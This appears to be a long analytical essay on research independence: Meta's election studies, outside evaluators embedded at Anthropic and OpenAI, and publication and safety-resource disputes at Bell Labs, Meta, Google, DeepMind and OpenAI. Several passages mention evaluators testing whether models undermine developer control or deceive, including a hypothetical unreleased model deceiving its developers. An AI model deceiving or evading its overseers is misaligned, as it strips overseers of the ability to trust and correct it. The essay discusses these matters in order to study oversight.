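Academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election had much better terms than Dong or Olivieri. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the research but did not pay the academics. It could check the papers for private information and legal problems but could not veto the findings. The academic lead authors had the final say over each paper's contents, and the team registered its analyses in advance so that nobody could quietly drop one with awkward results.

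The project's researchers ran experiments that no outsider could have run alone. In one, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. This changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it did not noticeably change their political attitudes over three months.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In a 2023 article in *Science*, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the project should not be a model for others because it had achieved only "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data, which the academics could not access directly, and knew far more about how the company collected and stored it. The academics could request any analysis except one that relied on data they did not know existed. Meta also decided whether the project would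 happen at all and how much staff time to give it.

A later dispute showed how much Meta's control over its platforms could matter even without a veto. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its news feed around the election, which reduced the share of untrustworthy news people saw by about a quarter. The experiment had therefore compared the time-ordered feed with a ranked feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual. The original researchers replied that they had never claimed their results would hold at all times. Both points can be correct, but a reader who took the study as a test of Facebook's normal algorithm would have been misled, and only Meta could have rerun the experiment under normal conditions.

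### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to offer outside evaluators similar access to their systems, which raised the same questions about what evaluators may publish and who decides what they see. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised in September to give independent evaluators access. Most of the evaluators are nonprofits or small research companies without a university's backing.

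In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for six evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. They work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, a point Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It can still require narrow redactions, which EconoTimes describes as covering "certain sensitive findings" in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's reason is that some information could help malicious users or competitors. It also says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially.

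These terms improved on what METR had before. In the spring of 2026, it had studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication. The details differ from one evaluator to the next:

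- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within the run and the access they have agreed on. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned.
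- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

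Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Neither Dong nor Olivieri had such protection. This protection may be hard to apply, though, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential too, and OpenAI can ask to have that evidence removed for that reason.

Another of Apollo's terms bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's records, it can report it. If there are no records and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say over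 the kind of evidence that insiders are best placed to provide.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the concessions Transluce made. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI reads it first and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI also approves which staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

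The most restrictive term covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one of them but is not allowed to publish any results about it. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers while the released ones behaved well, the public report could describe only the good behaviour. The complete version would go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also take disputes there. The committee could act on a finding that the public never sees, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it did.

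| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Sensitive non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information; employees' accounts that nobody can confirm | How the redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
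| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

The evaluator's right to describe what is missing is the biggest improvement over the drug-trial contracts. None of the Danish papers from the 1990s disclosed the sponsor's control over them. An evaluator who writes that a company removed the main evidence for a conclusion at least warns readers to be careful, and may embarrass the company into removing less.

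Critics have focused on how much access evaluators get to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that the field has no settled standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships.

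Von Arx said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots," which is close to Wagner's complaint about Meta. A worried employee is also unlikely to approach an evaluator if the company will hear about it before the conversation has properly started.

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and the evaluators want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the terms. An evaluator in that position has some reason to be lenient with the company, even if it takes no money, just as a medical school does when it hopes to run a sponsor's next trial. METR's record so far suggests it has resisted this pressure fairly well.

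### What METR could publish about Anthropic

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed report yet to come out of such an arrangement. It estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models now that AI does part of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

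METR was able to publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also published much of the uncertainty around this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

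Anthropic had a broad right to redact "any non-public information", and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. Readers can therefore see what METR concluded and roughly how sure it was, but they cannot check most of its reasoning.

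The terms did allow one comparison that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, which METR had read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about this level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

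A formal veto mattered less than what the report was about. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written in October under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. The review called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to its comments. The November report was based on better access but lost most of its best evidence. Anthropic seems to have been willing to let METR criticise it but not to let competitors learn how it works, which fits the distinction between non-disparagement and confidentiality. This record is much better than that of Boots or Apotex, but it covers only a few reports, and a company may behave differently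 when a finding threatens a release.

Some signs suggest that the reviews have influenced Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in the company's February risk report did not support the report's conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public report in line with changes the two had discussed.

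METR's November report was relevant to a more important question, whether Anthropic had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Early that month, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day after METR published, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from the public version that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the report or seen the redacted material. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's report may have contributed to this change, which gave investors and regulators information they could use. But Anthropic had been close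 to this position before METR published, so it might have made the same announcement anyway.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

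## Publication rights inside industrial labs

METR's contract with Anthropic at least sets out what the company may remove from a report. Companies' own researchers have mostly relied on custom instead. Their managers let most papers through but could stop any of them. Bell Labs, Facebook's AI lab and Google DeepMind all worked this way, and their histories show how long such a custom lasts and what happens when someone tests it.

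### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, set up Bell Labs in 1925. The lab's scientists published the first account of the transistor and Claude Shannon's theory of information. AT&T could pay for such work because it was a regulated monopoly. Its local telephone companies paid it a small percentage of their revenue, part of which funded research, and regulators generally let them recover the payment through customers' bills. AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, paid for much of the development work.

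Because of its monopoly, AT&T also lost little by publishing. Another company could read a Bell Labs paper but could not use it to take AT&T's telephone customers. Publishing helped the lab hire people who might otherwise have chosen a university, and perhaps hire them for less, if they resembled the biologists in Stern's wage study.

Managers and patent lawyers read papers before release. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first working transistor in December 1947, and Bell Labs kept it secret for about six months while its lawyers prepared patent applications. Bell Labs showed the device to the armed forces, then announced it on 30 June 1948, and the physicists' paper came out in July. Shannon had to wait longer to publish his work on secret codes, because his 1945 report was classified. A version came out in 1949.

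In 1952 AT&T taught companies that had paid a $25,000 advance on royalties how to make transistors. Four years later it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents to most American companies for free and to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. A court could enforce that agreement, but it could not have made AT&T keep publishing.

Bell Labs published a great deal of physics, but this custom did not extend to everything it invented. In 1934 the engineer Clarence Hickman had a working answering machine that recorded callers on magnetic tape. AT&T's managers saw it as a threat to the company's main business because they feared people would use the telephone less if they knew someone could record them. The company kept the work quiet and did not sell the machine. The historian Mark Clark pieced the story together from company archives and published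 it in 1993.

AT&T's successors ended much of Bell Labs' publishing without having to ban it. The government broke up AT&T's monopoly in 1984, and in 1996 Bell Labs passed to Lucent, an equipment maker with competitors. In 2008 Lucent's successor, Alcatel-Lucent, pulled out of basic physics research. Physicists there might still have been allowed to publish, but their jobs no longer produced much research to report.

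### LeCun's terms at Facebook

Yann LeCun had worked at Bell Labs and tried to reproduce its freedom at Facebook, now Meta. When the company approached him in 2013, he was a professor at New York University and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science soon after he took the job, he recalled telling Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that he would not leave the university or New York. Facebook accepted both conditions, and he kept his university post part-time while running the new lab from an office up the street.

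In TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), LeCun said he had been given "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organise the lab, and he chose to build it around open research. He did not mention a right to publish. By 2020 the lab, known as FAIR, was publishing almost all of its work and releasing most of its code. Its researchers' freedom to publish therefore seems to have depended on LeCun's authority as director, since their contracts are not known to have guaranteed it. LeCun himself was better protected because his university post gave him somewhere else to do academic research.

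His argument for openness was partly commercial. He said that the best scientists would not join a company that forbade them to talk about their work, and that Facebook was never more than a few months ahead of or behind Google anyway. A rival that copied a technique would still lack Facebook's services and their users. AT&T had been in a similar position with its telephone network.

The arrangement lasted about twelve years. LeCun also had some influence on a major product decision, the 2023 release of Llama 2, a language model that outsiders could download and adapt. By his own account, reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders debated the release every week, and he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued for it until Zuckerberg agreed. If this account is right, LeCun helped change what the company did by persuading Zuckerberg, since a right to publish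 papers would not have let him release the model.

Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025 after falling behind competitors. Zuckerberg created TBD Lab to connect FAIR with the Llama team, and FAIR was drawn into TBD Lab's short-term goals. Meta had been pressing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. That autumn, it began to require an additional review before FAIR could publish, according to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. Some researchers saw the review as a new restriction, and LeCun told colleagues in September that perhaps he should quit as chief scientist.

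heise online reported that a Meta spokesperson denied the company had prevented anyone from publishing. This may be true, since an extra review can delay papers or discourage people from writing them without blocking any.

LeCun told staff in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company that Meta planned to work with, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). Publication was at most part of his reason for leaving. In a later interview with the Financial Times, summarised for Futurism by Landymore, he attributed much of his decision to his relations with Zuckerberg and with Alexandr Wang, the much younger executive who had become his boss. French Tech Journal also mentions talk of restricting publications after FAIR lost its independence.

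The public learned about the new review only because employees talked to reporters. There is no report that Meta withdrew it, even though it had upset LeCun, one of the most famous scientists in the field. His reputation had helped to establish the custom, but it was not enough to sustain it once Zuckerberg wanted something else from the lab.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

A dispute at Google in 2020 showed what could happen when a researcher challenged a decision to block a paper. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team. That year they wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others about the risks of ever-larger language models, which Google was building. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that training such models used a lot of energy, that the models absorbed prejudices from more text than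 anyone could check, and that people could mistake their fluent output for understanding.

A manager approved the paper in October and the authors submitted it to a conference. In November Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, later said that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Other Google researchers replied that the company often approved papers at short notice, and that reviewers normally checked for confidential information and did not judge how well a paper covered earlier research.

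Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and exactly what they had said, and agreed on a clearer process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would work out a date to leave.

On 2 December Kacholia wrote that Google would not meet the conditions and accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. She justified the haste by citing an email in which Gebru had told colleagues that their diversity efforts at Google made no difference. Google has always called this a resignation. Gebru says that Google fired her, and that she had only offered to discuss a leaving date. Either way, Google decided when she left. Hirschman's theory predicts that managers will listen to someone who can easily leave, but here Gebru's threat to leave gave Google's managers a quick way to end the dispute.

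Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. She had reportedly used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Many employers would dismiss someone for that, so her case is weaker evidence of retaliation over a paper than Gebru's. It does show how hard it can be for an employee to gather evidence about a publication dispute without breaching a confidentiality rule.

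Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review earlier that year. Authors had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. When researchers wrote a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube, a senior manager told them to "strike a positive tone". A draft had warned that these systems could spread disinformation. The published version instead emphasised that they could promote accurate information, and it did not credit Google's researchers.

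Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for how Gebru's departure had made some of them feel. In February 2021 the company announced new procedures for handling sensitive departures. Research managers promised a smoother review of papers by the middle of the year and began to test a questionnaire that would show authors in advance which projects carried risks. These changes may have spared later authors a demand to withdraw a paper weeks after its approval, but Google still made the final decision on whether to publish.

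Google's objections had some scientific merit. Gebru and her co-authors had repeated a well-known estimate of the emissions from developing one language model. In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that this estimate was about 88 times too high. Both papers were public, so readers could compare them, and Google did not need to stop Gebru's paper to correct it.

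Google could not have stopped the paper entirely. It could remove its employees' names, but it could not make Bender withdraw because she did not work there. The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it and Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". It became one of the most widely discussed papers in AI, partly because Google tried to suppress it. Researchers who expect trouble may gain more from an outside co-author than from an internal policy on academic freedom.

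It is much less clear whether the paper changed Google's products. Google announced LaMDA, a large conversational model, in May 2021 and a model with 540 billion parameters the following year, but it did not open a chatbot to the general public until 2023. Dean told staff in late 2022 that Google had more reputation to lose than a startup. The dispute may have added to this caution, but a large company with a profitable search engine had many other reasons to be careful. When ChatGPT began to threaten that search engine, Google quickly released a competitor.

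### DeepMind's six-month embargo

ChatGPT relied on the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers had described in a 2017 paper for anyone to use. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the company would share research only after turning it into products. That April, Google merged its Brain research group, where much of this work had taken place, with DeepMind.

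DeepMind had a long tradition of open research, but no known term of its 2014 sale to Google protected publication, although the founders had bargained over military use and an ethics board. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. TNW's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited seven current and former scientists. Under the reported rules, "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and authors often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

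A six-month wait is not in itself a break with the older tradition, since Bell Labs kept the transistor secret for about as long. DeepMind made a larger change by stopping some papers altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said the company had held back work showing Google's models performing poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind replied that its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that DeepMind did not block papers about security flaws, but gave the affected company time to fix the flaws first.

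DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, so counting them would not reveal the effect of its new publication rules. That would require knowing which results were missing, and outsiders learned about the rules but not about most of the findings withheld under them. The report about the rules did not lead DeepMind to announce a reversal.

As far as outsiders know, these rules still apply. The visible changes in 2026 have been to what DeepMind's researchers work on and who leads them. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that won DeepMind's scientists a Nobel prize, had moved to other work within the previous year. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis, the co-founder most closely associated with the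 lab's scientific culture, stepped down as chief executive in August to become chairman, and that Dean left to start a company. Employees told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting to Google's headquarters in California.

None of this formally restricts publication. But if Google moves a biologist to Gemini, she loses much of her freedom to publish, because the strictest rules cover papers on generative AI. Researchers who trusted Hassabis or Dean to defend a paper now depend on people who have made them no promises.

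### OpenAI's economists

The disputes at Meta and DeepMind were mostly about techniques that a competitor could copy. A disagreement at OpenAI was about research into how AI affects workers and the economy, where the findings could be awkward for the company even if they were useless to a competitor.

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's work on preparing for highly capable AI, and his team included economists. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that the constraints on publishing had "become too much". He said he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about because OpenAI's work was now so prominent and so many people reviewed it from different angles. Fortune (2024) reported that the company disbanded his team and moved the economists. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, they came under OpenAI's first chief economist, Aaron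 Chatterji, who reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser to Bill Clinton. Google similarly began to transfer its AI responsibility team to global affairs in 2026.

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company. Four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms and that this had contributed to at least two departures. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of Wired's report.

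OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI deploys AI as well as studying it, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions. That is a reasonable demand to make of a company, but as a rule for publishing research it would hold back the findings that outsiders most need, because a serious problem often has no solution when someone first measures it.

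The accusations became more specific in the spring of 2026. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders describes a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun in which unnamed sources said that Lehane had stopped or sidelined five projects. The projects concerned AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, differences between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. One source said that OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution. Lehane told Sun that he wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics", explaining why he preferred some projects without denying that others lost out.

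Nobody outside OpenAI knows what these studies would have found. Some may have been poor research, and Saunders accepts that long-run forecasts about such a new technology are hard to defend. OpenAI has also published on one of these subjects. Its 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, which Cunningham co-wrote, found that the gap between men and women had narrowed dramatically. The subject was evidently not forbidden, but the result was good news for the company, so its publication is little evidence of what OpenAI would do with bad news.

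Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which has published research on people who let its model Claude make personal decisions for them and later regretted it. Another Anthropic study found that junior engineers using Claude finished their tasks only slightly faster and understood the work less well. As Saunders says, publishing bad results is part of Anthropic's brand, and the company is selective in other ways. Its openness on these subjects could end if its managers decided it was bad for business.

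From the departures at OpenAI, the public learned which questions had been neglected and got some idea of who was responsible. The economists did not get their studies published, and OpenAI has not announced a change of policy. Cunningham now works on AI capabilities at METR, where OpenAI's managers cannot stop him from publishing. But he no longer has access to OpenAI's data on hundreds of millions of users, which no other employer can give him.

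### When a lab should keep quiet

LeCun makes the fullest case for publishing in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a senior Google executive. He argues that scientists need to publish for their careers, especially when a product may be twenty years away, and that outside citations help managers recognise good work. He also argues that publishing keeps researchers from fooling themselves. He has seen ideas rise through company hierarchies and come to look amazing because nobody had challenged them.

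An extreme example comes from Bell Labs, where the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön reported a series of spectacular results on molecular electronics between 1998 and 2001. His managers and co-authors accepted them. In 2002 outside physicists noticed that his papers on different experiments contained identical random noise. An investigation found that he had fabricated or falsified data, and Bell Labs fired him. If the papers had stayed internal, the company might have spent years trying to build products from them.

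LeCun accepts that secrecy makes more sense as research gets closer to a product. Google's experience with the transformer suggests that it can make sense earlier. The 2017 paper described a general technique rather than a product, yet it became the foundation of a competitor to Google's main business. AT&T had no worry that the transistor would lead to such a competitor. A lab with strong competitors has much more to lose by publishing. Meta and Google let researchers publish nearly everything when few people were paying for language models.

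LeCun also argues that secretive companies struggle to build leading research groups, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about how they train their main models and still attract many of the best-known researchers, including some from Google. He believes these companies are mainly scaling up known ideas and will miss the next important one, and he may be right. Until that happens, their success gives managers at other companies a good reason to copy their secrecy.

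Labs may also restrict publication for security reasons, since papers on unfixed weaknesses can help attackers. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. It then released larger versions in stages and published the whole model that November, after finding no strong evidence of harm. Critics thought the precaution excessive, but OpenAI had said what it was withholding and why.

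When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. Staff who review papers face the same temptation to cite security when their real reason is commercial, or to cite commercial reasons when they want to avoid embarrassment.

A training method is valuable to a competitor whether it makes the company look good or bad. But a finding that Gemini did poorly on a test would usually give a competitor very little to copy, and a study of women's use of ChatGPT would give a criminal nothing. If a lab holds back mainly results like the last two, its commercial and security explanations become hard to believe. DeepMind and OpenAI have been accused of holding back some such results, though the evidence comes largely from anonymous employees.

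A contract could, for example, let the company remove trade secrets from a paper and delay it for ninety days to fix a security flaw, but forbid the company to object because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research obtained a similar ban from OpenAI, but none of the employees in these disputes is known to have had one.

### The papers nobody hears about

Gebru's paper became famous because she fought for it and had prominent allies and a co-author outside Google. A junior researcher who receives the same message from a vice-president may drop the paper and start another. Suppose a lab blocks 40 papers in a year, and 35 authors accept the decision, four complain internally, and one resigns and talks to a reporter. The public hears about only one dispute and may take it for an exception.

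Reporters also depend on people who feel strongly enough to talk, and those people may exaggerate or misunderstand a manager's reasons. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often labs suppress research, which could be more or less often than they suggest. They are probably a better guide to how labs do it. In most of them, managers asked for another review, a different tone or a more useful project, without having to forbid anything outright.

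To show it was not hiding bad results, a lab could record every paper its researchers submitted for review and publish yearly totals of those it approved, delayed and blocked, with the reasons. Transluce's promise to list the requests that OpenAI refused is similar. Such a record would still miss studies like the five at OpenAI if managers stopped them before anyone wrote a paper. To catch those, the lab would have to register projects when they began, as medical journals require for drug trials. Competitors would learn a lot from a public register, so the lab might have to show it in confidence to an outside auditor, who could report how many projects had disappeared.

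## Promises of independence and resources to safety teams

Besides permission to publish, a safety team needs chips, access to new models before customers get them, and someone at the company willing to delay a release because of what the team finds.

### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders secured an ethics board by contract when they sold the company to Google. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that before the $600 million sale, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. The agreement put the board in control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. One source told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another said that all three founders sat on the board.

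Neither company has published the agreement, but Hodson's description suggests two weaknesses. The board would gain control only once AGI existed, and experts disagree about what would count as AGI, so Google could have argued for years that it did not exist yet. Enforcement would also have been awkward, because DeepMind would have been suing Google, its owner. The founders might have been able to sue if they had signed personally, but none is known to have tried.

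DeepMind set up weaker oversight for its health care work. In 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, started a division to build Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient's condition was getting worse. He appointed a panel of prominent outsiders to review the work, and he wrote that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". One panel member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. According to Hodson's sources, Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended it by saying that its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

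In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Panel members could complain in public but had no power to stop the takeover. The hospitals were in a stronger position because DeepMind said it would transfer their contracts to Google only with their consent. Most agreed the following year, but a hospital trust in Yeovil did not.

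DeepMind's managers spent several years asking for more independence for the whole lab. They proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

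DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, and they used it to get a promise about a technology that did not yet exist. When they later wanted independence for their existing technology, Google owned the lab and was covering its losses, which Hodson puts at £282 million in 2017. The founders still had some power, because many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. But they also had money at stake. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had postponed by two years the date when they could leave with their full payout from the sale.

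The limit on military use did not last either, since Google has signed military contracts covering the Gemini models that DeepMind builds. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, one engineer told Fortune that the loss of independence was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's best-known promise to a safety team was more specific. In July 2023 the company announced the Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged to this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

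For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20%. One said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the final year.

These readings differ enormously. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023:

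| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% in every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% in every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Most of it at the end | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |

In the first year, the team could expect 20,000 chips on the most generous reading and 1,000 on the least generous, under which nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. The words "secured to date" also fixed the amount as the company grew. If OpenAI's supply of chips doubled every year, it would have 800,000 in the fourth year, and a team with 5,000 would have about 0.6% of the total.

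In practice, the Superalignment team got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

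Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever stopped working with the team, and no one left on it had enough influence to argue for its chips. If these sources are right, the team's resources depended heavily on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, which would mean that even a co-founder with a board seat couldn't get the company to deliver what it had announced.

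Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. According to Fortune (2024), he also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about controlling future ones.

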